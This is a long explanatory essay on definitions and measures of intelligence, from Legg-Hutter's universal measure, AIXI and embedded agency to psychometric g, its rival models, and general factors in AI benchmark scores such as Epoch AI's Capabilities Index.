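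The standard reply is that real problems have structure. Tomorrow's weather tends to resemble today's, and a dropped cup falls. Most of the problems in the theorem's average have no such patterns, so doing badly on them matters little. Legg and Hutter similarly consider only computable environments, because most others would be infinitely complex and offer an agent little to learn from. Their measure also gives simpler environments more weight, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

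The reply correctly shows that we should favour some environments over others, but the argument also requires that weights based on program length match the world's actual structure, and the reply leaves this open. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Choosing the weights by studying which problems agents meet would be more convincing, but the measure would then no longer be universal.

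The theorem also came up in a public dispute in late 2025 between AI researcher Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun argued that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general" even if they can't solve every conceivable problem. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

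*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, February 2026) argues that AI developers should stop aiming for generality. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, they say that definitions of artificial general intelligence either describe true generality, which conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem, or cover only what humans can do, which isn't general. In reply to Hassabis, they say that the brain can handle only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, and that we feel general because we can't see our blind spots.

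The fraction is tiny, as it is for every finite machine. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 20 switches has to cover about a million combinations, so there are about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible rules. With a few hundred switches, nothing of realistic size could learn more than a tiny fraction of the rules. The size of the fraction is therefore a poor way to show that humans in particular are specialised. Magnus Carlsen is a better example. He is the best human chess player, but computers beat him easily, so he seems good at chess only by human standards.

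Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Hassabis can accept the theorem and still call the brain general, because he means that it can learn a very wide range of the things people encounter. LeCun doesn't have to deny this, because he calls the brain narrow compared with all possible problems. They would disagree about facts if they named a set of tasks and made different predictions about how well one system could learn them all. Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal also depends on such a set, because they want AI that can learn to exceed humans at "anything important" that we do, and someone has to decide what is important.

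### Chollet's definition: how efficiently a system learns

Leike and Hutter point out that a program could do well on the universal measure without learning anything, by storing a huge table of what AIXI would do in its first steps and copying it. If the table is long enough, the program's score comes as close to AIXI's as you like. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks any measure of skill has a similar problem, because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice.

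In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He takes account of its priors, meaning the relevant knowledge it starts with, its experience, and how far it has to go beyond what it has seen. Leaving out most of the details, the score for one task is

$$\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

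Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new puzzle that is equally difficult for both, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs another 10 units of experience and the other needs 90. The denominator, which adds knowledge and experience, is 20 for the first system and 100 for the second, so by this definition the first is five times as intelligent on this task, even though they would tie on a test of skill alone.

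Legg and Hutter also reward fast learning, but they don't subtract what an agent knew at the start. They argue that the definition shouldn't include efficient use of resources, because if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. That is a fair objection to counting brain size or computing power. It is weaker against Chollet, who counts information, because we do tend to think that a child who grasps a rule from two examples is quicker than one who needs fifty.

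Chollet also limits his score to a stated scope of tasks instead of claiming that it is universal. He recommends comparing machines with people on tasks that rely on a few kinds of knowledge people have from early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist, and he built the ARC puzzles on this basis. This fits the reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, because he specifies which problems matter rather than appealing to all possible ones.

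Chollet's definition still produces a single number. It averages efficiency over all the tasks in the scope, weighting each task by how much we value skill at it. A system that learns geometry quickly and manners slowly can therefore get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. The definition also measures priors and experience with program lengths, so the exact score is uncomputable and depends on a reference machine. In practice, priors and experience, which form the denominator, may be the hardest part to measure. When a language model has been trained on much of the internet, nobody knows how much of that training was relevant to a particular puzzle.

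### An agent outside its world

AIXI has another problem that better weights wouldn't fix. Its definition draws a fixed line between agent and environment, so the agent is not physically part of the world it acts in. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's division between mind and matter. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and knows that nothing on the screen can rewrite their brain. A robot that reasoned like AIXI could predict that a falling rock would break its camera, but would assume that no rock could change how it chooses actions.

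Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, is smaller than her world, can think about and alter herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, but any actual AI system is in Emmy's position, since it runs on chips that can overheat and that people can switch off.

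An agent smaller than its world can't learn the way AIXI does. AIXI begins with a list of complete hypotheses about its environment and removes those that don't fit what it observes. Emmy can't store even one complete hypothesis about a world that contains her. AIXI's list is also incomplete, because it covers only computable environments. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so the list leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out.

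An agent that reasons about itself can also fail at a choice that looks trivial. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program and looks for proofs about what would follow from each choice. Suppose it proves the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." It then takes the $5. This makes the statement true, because in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, if you can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, you can prove the statement. So the agent will find this proof if it searches for long enough, and will always take the $5. AIXI avoids this problem only because it treats its own actions as free choices made from outside the world.

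Demski and Garrabrant classify the open problems, including how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself, but don't offer solutions. They want a theory of Emmy as clear as AIXI is for Alexei, so their criticism is of the closed boundary and is compatible with a single scale of intelligence.

### Attempts to put the agent inside

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, proposed what they call the first formal measure of intelligence for agents fully inside their environment. They first have the agent share its memory with the environment, which can therefore overwrite it. They then have the environment carry out all the agent's computation, so that thinking takes time and space in the world. In the most extreme version, the agent is just some of the bits on the environment's tape.

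This removes AIXI's special status, but the problems of self-reference remain. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents of this kind that can modify themselves. In one model based on formal logic, such an agent can put off an important task forever, roughly because it leaves the task to its future self, which reasons in the same way. Wyeth and Hutter think that Orseau and Ring's extreme version captures all the problems of embedded agents but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

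Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, which adds an imaginary device, an oracle, that lets the agent reason about worlds containing agents as powerful as itself. This closes the gap in AIXI's list. A real computer can also approximate the oracle, more closely the longer it runs. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know how it would treat its own improvement.

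They also analyse the most obvious repair, letting the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. In one simple world, the reward equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. Someone who picks the actions maliciously can stop this agent from ever learning that rule. A technical correction to its probabilities solves the problem for worlds without chance. They don't know whether the uncorrected agent would fail in practice, since it might never choose those actions.

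*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) questions the idea of intelligent software. A program does nothing until hardware interprets it, and the same program may behave differently on a different interpreter. Bennett regards Leike and Hutter's result as an example of this problem, since AIXI's performance depends on the machine that reads its programs. He calls the separation of software minds from hardware bodies "computational dualism". In his alternative, the agent, its body and its surroundings are all parts of one environment, and a finite vocabulary determines what a given body can represent and do. Within that vocabulary, the best learner chooses the least specific rule that fits the examples.

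Bennett draws on enactivism, one of the holistic theories, but he derives an upper limit on intelligence and describes the "most intelligent" choice of rule and vocabulary. Evidently, one can treat mind and world as inseparable and still measure intelligence on one scale.

Bennett claims that his limit is objective, which seems too strong. His proof assumes that every task in the vocabulary is equally likely, on the grounds that nature favors no goal. That is still a choice of weights, and the tasks an agent actually meets could be distributed very differently. The choice of vocabulary also affects the result, much as the choice of reference machine does for AIXI. Bennett removes the dependence on vocabulary by looking for the best one, but concedes that no finite system could use the vocabulary that sets the upper limit.

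Bennett also concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. His argument gives a reason to expect limits, because every body restricts what an agent can do. The prediction about safety also depends on how far above human performance those limits lie, which he doesn't estimate.

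## Test scores of people: what a general factor shows

Legg and Hutter started from a definition of intelligence and derived a score from it. Psychologists who study people have mostly started from test scores instead, giving many tests to the same group and examining how the scores correlate. Their best-established finding is that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between two sets of scores, and 0 means no linear relation.) For example, people who know more words than average also tend to be better than average at puzzles with shapes, although there are many exceptions.

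Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether the g factor, which summarises this pattern, also causes it.

### Spearman's schoolboys

Spearman found the first general factor in 1904, using very small groups. At an English preparatory school he had exam results for 33 boys, tested how finely they could tell two tones apart, and obtained a ranking of their musical ability. He observed these correlations (those for pitch and music cover only the 22 boys who took music lessons):

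| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All the numbers are positive. With one exception, they also never rise as you read to the right or downwards, and Spearman found this "hierarchy" even more striking. A single common cause would explain it. If subjects $i$ and $j$ have nothing in common except g, the correlation between them is the product of each one's correlation with g:

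$$r_{ij} = g_i \, g_j$$

We can check this with any four subjects. There are three ways to split them into two pairs, and if the scores have one common cause, multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give the same answer each time. For the first four subjects, Classics–French times English–Mathematics is 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53, and the other two products are 0.52 and 0.47. These are fairly close, but with so few boys they can't be strong evidence of one cause.

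Spearman also thought that measurement error made the relationship look weaker than it was. Among 24 village children, ratings of cleverness and common sense had an average correlation of 0.38 with tests of sight, hearing and the sense of weight. He corrected for error by dividing this figure by a measure of how well the ratings agreed with one another and the sense tests with one another. The result was slightly more than 1, which is impossible for a true correlation and shows how rough the correction was. After averaging it with other estimates, he concluded that the element common to the ratings was the same as the element common to the sense tests. He attributed it to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". By adding the words in brackets he conceded a lot, since a group of functions might not be one capacity.

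His simple theory failed on larger data sets, where some tests correlated with each other more than their shared link to g could explain. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), doubts that anyone still seriously defends the theory in its original form. Psychologists added more factors to account for the extra correlations. In the usual modern arrangement, g is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge are in the middle, and narrow skills are at the bottom.

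### What the arithmetic guarantees

Suppose that four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. Their correlation matrix is

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. The four tests are interchangeable here, so they get equal weights. Each row of the matrix adds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is the component's eigenvalue, the amount of variance it captures. Each test has a variance of 1, so the total is 4, and the first component accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of it. The other three components account for 12.5% each.

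*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in real test batteries. A share that large need not reflect one powerful cause, since the calculation above used only the correlations. Shalizi stresses that algebra guarantees a general factor whenever all the correlations are positive. When he made up random positive correlations between five imaginary tests a thousand times, a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. The size of the first factor therefore adds little to what we already knew from the correlations.

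The correlations are a discovery, because they are not mathematically guaranteed. Psychologists might have found that talents trade off against each other, with people who are good with words being worse than average with shapes. Hardly anyone disputes "psychometric g", Krakauer's term for g as a summary of the correlations. The dispute is about "psychological g", a capacity inside people that makes the tests correlate.

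### Thomson's many small causes

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had realized by 1914 that Spearman's data didn't require a general factor, as Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) recount in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. In his model, the mind contains many independent elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random sample of them. The bonds might be pieces of knowledge, inherited traits or habits of thought.

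Suppose there are 1,000 elements, each test uses a random half of them, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 500. Any two tests share about 250 elements, which is half of what determines each score, so the expected correlation is 250/500 = 0.5. Four such tests have the same expected correlation matrix as before, with the same first eigenvalue of 2.5. But all four have only about 60 elements in common, and ten such tests would have about one.

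The model also reproduces Spearman's hierarchy. If one test uses a fraction $p_i$ of the elements and another uses $p_j$, the expected correlation is

$$r_{ij} = \sqrt{p_i \, p_j} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}$$

which is again a product of one number per test. It hardly matters whether each test takes a fixed number of elements or tosses a coin for each one, because the two procedures give nearly the same result when there are many elements, as Shalizi notes in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010).

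Shalizi ran a version of this model with 11 tests, 1,000 simulated people and 2,766 independent abilities. In a factor analysis, one factor described 48% of the variance, and the data passed a standard check for having only a single factor. The 48% was higher than usual, as the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%. He doesn't offer the model as a serious picture of thought. He says its biggest problem is that its g looks too good, since real intelligence tests fail the single-factor check.

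Tredoux (2025) offers a good reply on Spearman's behalf in *A Gaggle of g's*, arguing that Thomson has merely cut general ability into pieces. Any element that could help with any test is by definition a small piece of general ability, and the tests correlate only because Thomson assumes a common pool of such elements. Tredoux also points out that the fractions $p_i$ depend on how demanding each test is, not on chance, so Thomson can't claim that the laws of probability alone produce the hierarchy.

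Tredoux is right about the assumptions, but the two theories differ in what they imply about people. If g is a single capacity, such as mental speed, then two people with the same g are alike in that respect, and a drug that raised it would raise all their scores. In Thomson's model, two people with equal totals may have quite different strengths, and no single change would raise all their scores.

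Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised more specific objections, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues summarise in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). First, some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, although they should need only a few elements. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem similar but correlate only modestly, while some seemingly unrelated tasks correlate highly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, although it should weaken many if abilities draw randomly on a common pool. The first two objections count against purely random sampling. The third also counts against a single capacity, because a mind that can lose one ability and keep the rest evidently has separate parts. Shalizi cites the same kind of evidence against g.

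### Abilities that help one another

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism. Better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies help the child make more of that memory. Abilities that start out unrelated could become correlated in this way as children grow up. The model borrows its mathematics from ecology, where it describes how species affect one another's numbers. If some lakes were better than others on every measure, biologists probably wouldn't need a hidden "lake factor" to explain it, because interactions within each lake could produce the same pattern.

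Each ability $x_i$ grows according to the equation

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

The first term describes growth that is fast at first and then levels off at a limit $K_i$, which stands for resources such as the size of the relevant brain system. The constant $a_i$ sets the speed. The second term adds the help that the ability gets from all the others, and $M_{ij}$ is the strength of the help that ability $j$ gives to ability $i$. Growth stops when

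$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij} x_j$$

If 16 abilities each have a limit of 3 and each helps every other with a strength of 0.05, every ability ends up at 12, because 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. If one person instead has a limit of 4 for a single ability, that ability rises to about 13.1, and each of the other 15 rises to about 12.2 although their own limits have not changed.

Small advantages that spread like this are enough to produce a positive manifold. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose limits were completely uncorrelated. The final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the scores well. In a second simulation, the limits were correlated and the abilities did not help each other, which is closer to the usual idea of g. The pattern of scores was nearly the same. The result also held when about 5% of the links were harmful instead of helpful.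 When the abilities were divided into four groups and helped each other more within groups than between them, the scores showed four group factors with a general factor above them, as real test scores do.

The model can also explain why tests in the first three years of life predict almost nothing about scores at 18. Early scores depend on starting values and growth speeds, which don't affect the abilities' final levels. This is only a limited advantage, because in the simulation with correlated limits, scores also became steadily better predictors with age. The best evidence for mutualism would be experiments, preferably in children, in which training one ability made others grow.

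Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, keeps Thomson's idea of overlap but drops the random sampling. A test of verbal reasoning and a test with shapes each require processes of their own, but both require the test-taker to hold information in mind, stay on task and ignore distractions. These executive processes are involved in far more tests than any others, and they act as a bottleneck, because someone who loses track of the question can't make up for it with a large vocabulary. Unlike random sampling, the theory can therefore explain why some apparently narrow tests correlate strongly with g. In this theory, g is still a summary of several overlapping processes. For some purposes that is close to a general capacity, but Kovacs and Conway deny that a single thing is at work in all the tests.

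### The case for a real capacity

Psychologists who think of g as a real capacity can point to three findings that any rival has to explain.

Different test batteries yield almost the same g. Krakauer cites work in which general factors from independently built batteries correlated above 0.95. These correlations rule out the idea that g is an accident of one publisher's choice of questions, but they don't show that g has a single cause. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the totals on two separate sets of ten tests will correlate at 10/11, or 0.91, and on two sets of twenty at 20/21, or 0.95. Factor analysis raises the correlation further by removing much of what is specific to each test. The correlations will be this high whether the 0.5 comes from a single capacity, from Thomson's elements or from mutual help.

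Heritability is the share of the variation between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Van der Maas and colleagues report heritabilities between 0.5 and 0.8 from twin studies of cognitive tests, IQ and g. Shalizi prefers a meta-analysis that estimates 0.34 for IQ, using a narrower definition that counts only additive genetic effects. Neither figure shows how many causes the scores have. If genes account for half of the variation in each of Thomson's 1,000 independent elements, they also account for half of the variation in the sum. Shalizi gives the example of adding a person's height to the level of fat in their blood, which would produce a heritable but meaningless number. High heritability also doesn't mean that scores are fixed. Average IQ has risen by roughly 15 points per generation, much too fast for genetic change.

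Jensen found that the tests most closely tied to g also tend to be the most heritable, which fits g better than it fits the mutualism model. The mutualism model reproduces this finding only if the genetic influences on different abilities are correlated. Van der Maas and colleagues admit that adding such correlations undermines the idea of the model, although it needs only very weak ones.

Third, g predicts things people care about. In a 2015 meta-analysis covering more than 100,000 pupils, Bettina Roth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence test scores and school grades, after statistical corrections. Test scores therefore account for about 29% (0.54 squared) of the variance in grades. Part of the link may be circular, because intelligence tests grew out of attempts to predict success at school.

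The figures for work are more disputed. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated in 1998 that general mental ability correlates with job performance at 0.51, and this was the standard figure for two decades. Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31 in 2022, and in 2023 they estimated 0.22 using only studies from this century. These correlations correspond to 26%, 10% and 5% of the variance in job performance. Much of the disagreement is about how to correct for the fact that employers can usually study only the people they hired, who may differ less in ability than the applicants did. This can make the raw correlation too low. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers applied a large correction to many studies that didn't need it. Some critics reply that Sackett and colleagues correct too little.

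Even a correlation of 0.22 can be useful to an employer who hires thousands of people. But prediction doesn't require a single cause either. If most jobs draw on many of Thomson's elements, a test that samples many elements will predict performance in most jobs. The evidence justifies using a total score for some purposes, but it doesn't show whether that score reflects a single cause or many elements.

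### Which objections psychometricians accept

In his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reification, meaning that they had calculated a number and then treated it as a thing in the head. He also argued that the same correlations can be described without a dominant factor, as Thurstone did with his primary abilities, and that the mathematics doesn't favour either description. Most psychometricians, the specialists in mental measurement, accept both points as statements about mathematics. They reply that Thurstone's abilities correlate with one another once the analysis allows it, so a general factor reappears one level higher. That is a fair reply to the claim that g disappears under a different analysis, but it doesn't answer the charge of reification, since the higher-level factor is also a summary of correlations.

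Howard Gardner rejected the whole approach in *Frames of Mind* (1983) and proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). His evidence included brain injuries and prodigies, who may be brilliant at one thing and ordinary at the rest. Psychometricians accept that there are abilities narrower than g, and that ordinary intelligence tests measure little of what goes into dancing or comforting a friend. But they don't accept that the intelligences are independent, because tests of language, logic and spatial skill correlate with one another. Even music and Classics correlated at 0.63 among the boys Spearman studied. In the mutualism model, the disagreement is about how strong the links between groups of abilities are. If they are weak enough, the general factor disappears and the result resembles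 Gardner's theory. Real test scores suggest that the links are not that weak, at least among the abilities that tests usually cover.

Shalizi mainly argues that factor analysis can't discover causes, and many specialists agree. The statistician David Bartholomew thought that positive correlations gave an initial reason to believe in a common cause, but he acknowledged that another mechanism could have produced them. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), which he wrote with Mike Allerhand and Ian Deary, describes Spearman's and Thomson's models as statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different things about the brain. *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (2014), by the philosopher Kent Johnson, uses factor analysis as a case study of theories that the evidence can't distinguish. Even Jensen sometimes argued that g might not be a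 single process, which is in tension with his rejection of Thomson's model.

Critics have long complained that intelligence testing is circular, because new tests are chosen partly for agreeing with old ones. In *g, a statistical myth*, Shalizi extends the complaint to g, the general factor, because psychologists cite the correlations between such tests as evidence for it. Tests surely are chosen this way, but that can't fully explain the correlations, because Thurstone set out to find distinct abilities and his tests correlated anyway. Shalizi also grants that his argument doesn't show that g is unreal. He compares factor analysis to a stopped watch, which may show the right time but gives you no reason to believe it. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of the essay defends him against a critic but would find him more persuasive if he offered a believable theory without g that fitted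 the data. Mutualism and process overlap theory are now reasonable candidates, though neither has shown that g theorists are wrong.

### Differences within one species

Factor analysis works on differences between the people tested, so it can't detect anything they all share. Shalizi's students analyse data about cars, and the leading factor is roughly size, since bigger cars tend to be heavier, more powerful and more expensive. If every car in the data had a petrol engine, the engine would never show up as a factor, even though it makes them all move, because having one wouldn't distinguish any car from the others. Similarly, nearly everyone who takes an IQ test can use language, recognise objects and learn from a single instruction. These abilities may matter more to intelligence than anything that separates a score of 90 from a score of 110, but g wouldn't reflect them.

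For this reason g also reveals little about how a mind works. Psychology has long had one branch that studies mechanisms common to everybody and another that studies differences between individuals, a division that Lee Cronbach described in 1957. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that joining the two requires models of the mechanisms themselves, and a list of correlations isn't such a model.

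IQ scores also have no meaning outside a comparison group. A score of 115 means someone did better than about 84% of the people used to set the scale, usually people of the same age. If everyone's reasoning improved equally and the publishers reset the scale, all the scores would stay the same. To put an octopus or a chess program on that scale, we would first need tests that measure the same thing in it as in a person. The positive manifold in people doesn't show that such tests exist.

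Finding a general factor in another population doesn't remove this problem. Krakauer cites evidence for one in mice, and researchers have reported others in groups of people working together and in AI models. The factor in mice can help rank one mouse against another, but we can't use it to work out how many points separate a clever mouse from a dull human.

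## Test scores of AI systems: one dimension or several

The scores of AI models also form a positive manifold. A model that scores higher than others on science questions usually scores higher on programming and mathematics too, and several teams have found a strong general factor by treating models as test-takers. It is as hard to tell for models as it is for people whether that factor causes the correlations or only summarizes them. Developers also build each model to outperform the previous one and know many of the tests in advance, which are complications that psychologists rarely face.

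### From three factors to one

The first studies differed on the number of factors behind the scores. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance. As Krakauer recounts, they thought the scores mostly reflected acquired knowledge and skill, and proposed the term "artificial general achievement" instead of intelligence.

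Later work has mostly supported a single factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. The research group Epoch AI measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agree in ranking the same models, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One paragraph of Epoch AI's write-up swaps these last two figures, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in programming.

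The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival way of testing models, blames the early disagreement on the choice of models and tests. An ability that all the models in a sample share, or all lack, won't appear as a factor, just as having a petrol engine doesn't in Shalizi's car data. The team also finds it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and yet are jagged. But both claims can be true. If all models read clocks badly, they are jagged compared with people, yet clock reading doesn't distinguish one model from another.

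### Why old and new models shouldn't simply be pooled

Suppose that four old models take two tests and score either 20 or 30 on each, in all four possible combinations. Four new models score either 80 or 90, again in all four combinations. Within each generation the two tests are completely uncorrelated. If we pool the eight models, each score differs from the overall average of 55 by 30 points because of the model's generation and by another 5 points, up or down, because of the model itself. The correlation is then

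$$r = \frac{30^2}{30^2 + 5^2} = \frac{900}{925} \approx 0.97$$

We would get a similar result by comparing shoe size and vocabulary in children aged 3 to 18. Both increase with age, so they correlate strongly, although having bigger feet doesn't help children learn words.

Epoch AI warns that the correlations in its data depend partly on the range of models tested. One set of scores covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so there is more room for tests to rank them differently.

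Model size can have the same effect as release date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores, and concluded that the dominant factor appears to be a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. When Kearns built a statistical model that treats size separately, the dominant factor disappeared. The capabilities that remained predicted scores on unseen tests better than an earlier method, which condenses benchmark scores into principal components and predicts new scores from those. Someone who believes in a general capacity could reply that larger networks have more of it. If so, removing the effect of size also removes part of what we wanted to measure.

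Krakauer tries to remove the effect of time. His data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but only 19 of the models have scores on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Across these 19 models, the first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance. He then fits a straight line through each test's scores over time and keeps only each model's distance above or below the line. After this adjustment, the first component's share falls to 77%, and all ten pairwise correlations between the tests remain positive, with an average of 0.71.

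The general trend explains part of the pattern but far from all of it. Correcting for it may also remove too much. If a developer trains a larger model on more text and it improves at chemistry and poetry together, as we would expect from a general capacity, the straight-line correction would remove that improvement. But separate teams working on chemistry and poetry could also produce the same improvement, and scores alone don't distinguish these explanations.

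### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also divides his models by period and repeats the analysis on four tests:

| Period | Models | Share of variance in first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He calls this the rise and fall of G, where G is the general factor in AI. In his explanation, companies first all used larger networks and more data, so their models improved at everything together. They then specialised, some in programming and others in long chains of reasoning. With five tests instead of four, the share falls from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, each of which includes seven models.

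The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The first period contains three models and the last contains four. With three models there can be only two components, so the first must account for at least half of the variance, whatever the scores are. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test the last period statistically. In each sample he could test, he found only one significant factor.

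The tests themselves may also have caused some of the decline. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods. When most models score close to the maximum, the real differences between their scores shrink and measurement error makes up more of the remaining variation, so correlations fall. Pooling has the opposite effect, since it widens the range of scores and raises correlations.

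Krakauer also removes the general component from the scores of his 19 models. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the calculation itself produces negative correlations. The component gives the five tests almost equal weight, so after it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on some tests must therefore be below zero on others. If the five tests varied equally, the average correlation would be exactly −1/4, even if no model traded one ability for another.

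Scores in competition mathematics and graduate science still correlate at 0.59, and those in school mathematics and programming at 0.53. This suggests two clusters below the general factor, much like the broad abilities below g in people, although 19 models are too few to be confident.

### The Claude dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in a more varied set of tests. The first component accounts for about half of the variance, and its largest weights are all positive. A second component is borderline statistically significant. Models score high on it if they are good at tasks such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work but comparatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

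The essay describes two worlds that would both produce a large first component in test scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, but customers want models that have all of them, so developers work on each one.

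Epoch AI considers Claude's profile weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming tasks that a model carries out over many steps, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence, because such data would be less necessary if one ability governed everything. A better test would be whether general scores predict performance on an unusual task that no developer has prepared for. Outsiders would struggle to find such a task because they don't know what the models saw in training.

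An intermediate case is also possible. Training in one skill might improve closely related skills but do little for less related ones, much as abilities in the mutualism model strengthen each other more within groups than between them.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Averaging benchmark scores is a poor way to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once all models do well on them, and early models were never tested on the new ones. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks and solves this problem by estimating how difficult the benchmarks are and how capable the models are at the same time.

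It relies on item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have answered different questions. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which indicates how sharply it separates weaker from stronger models. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

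The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old test, which puts it level with that test. A second model scores 88% on the old test and 27% on a harder one, and a third model scores 73% on the harder test. The second model is two units above the old test and one unit below the harder one, so the tests are three units apart. The third model is one unit above the harder test and therefore four units above the old model, although those two never took the same test. The real calculation finds the values that best fit the scores for all the models and benchmarks at once.

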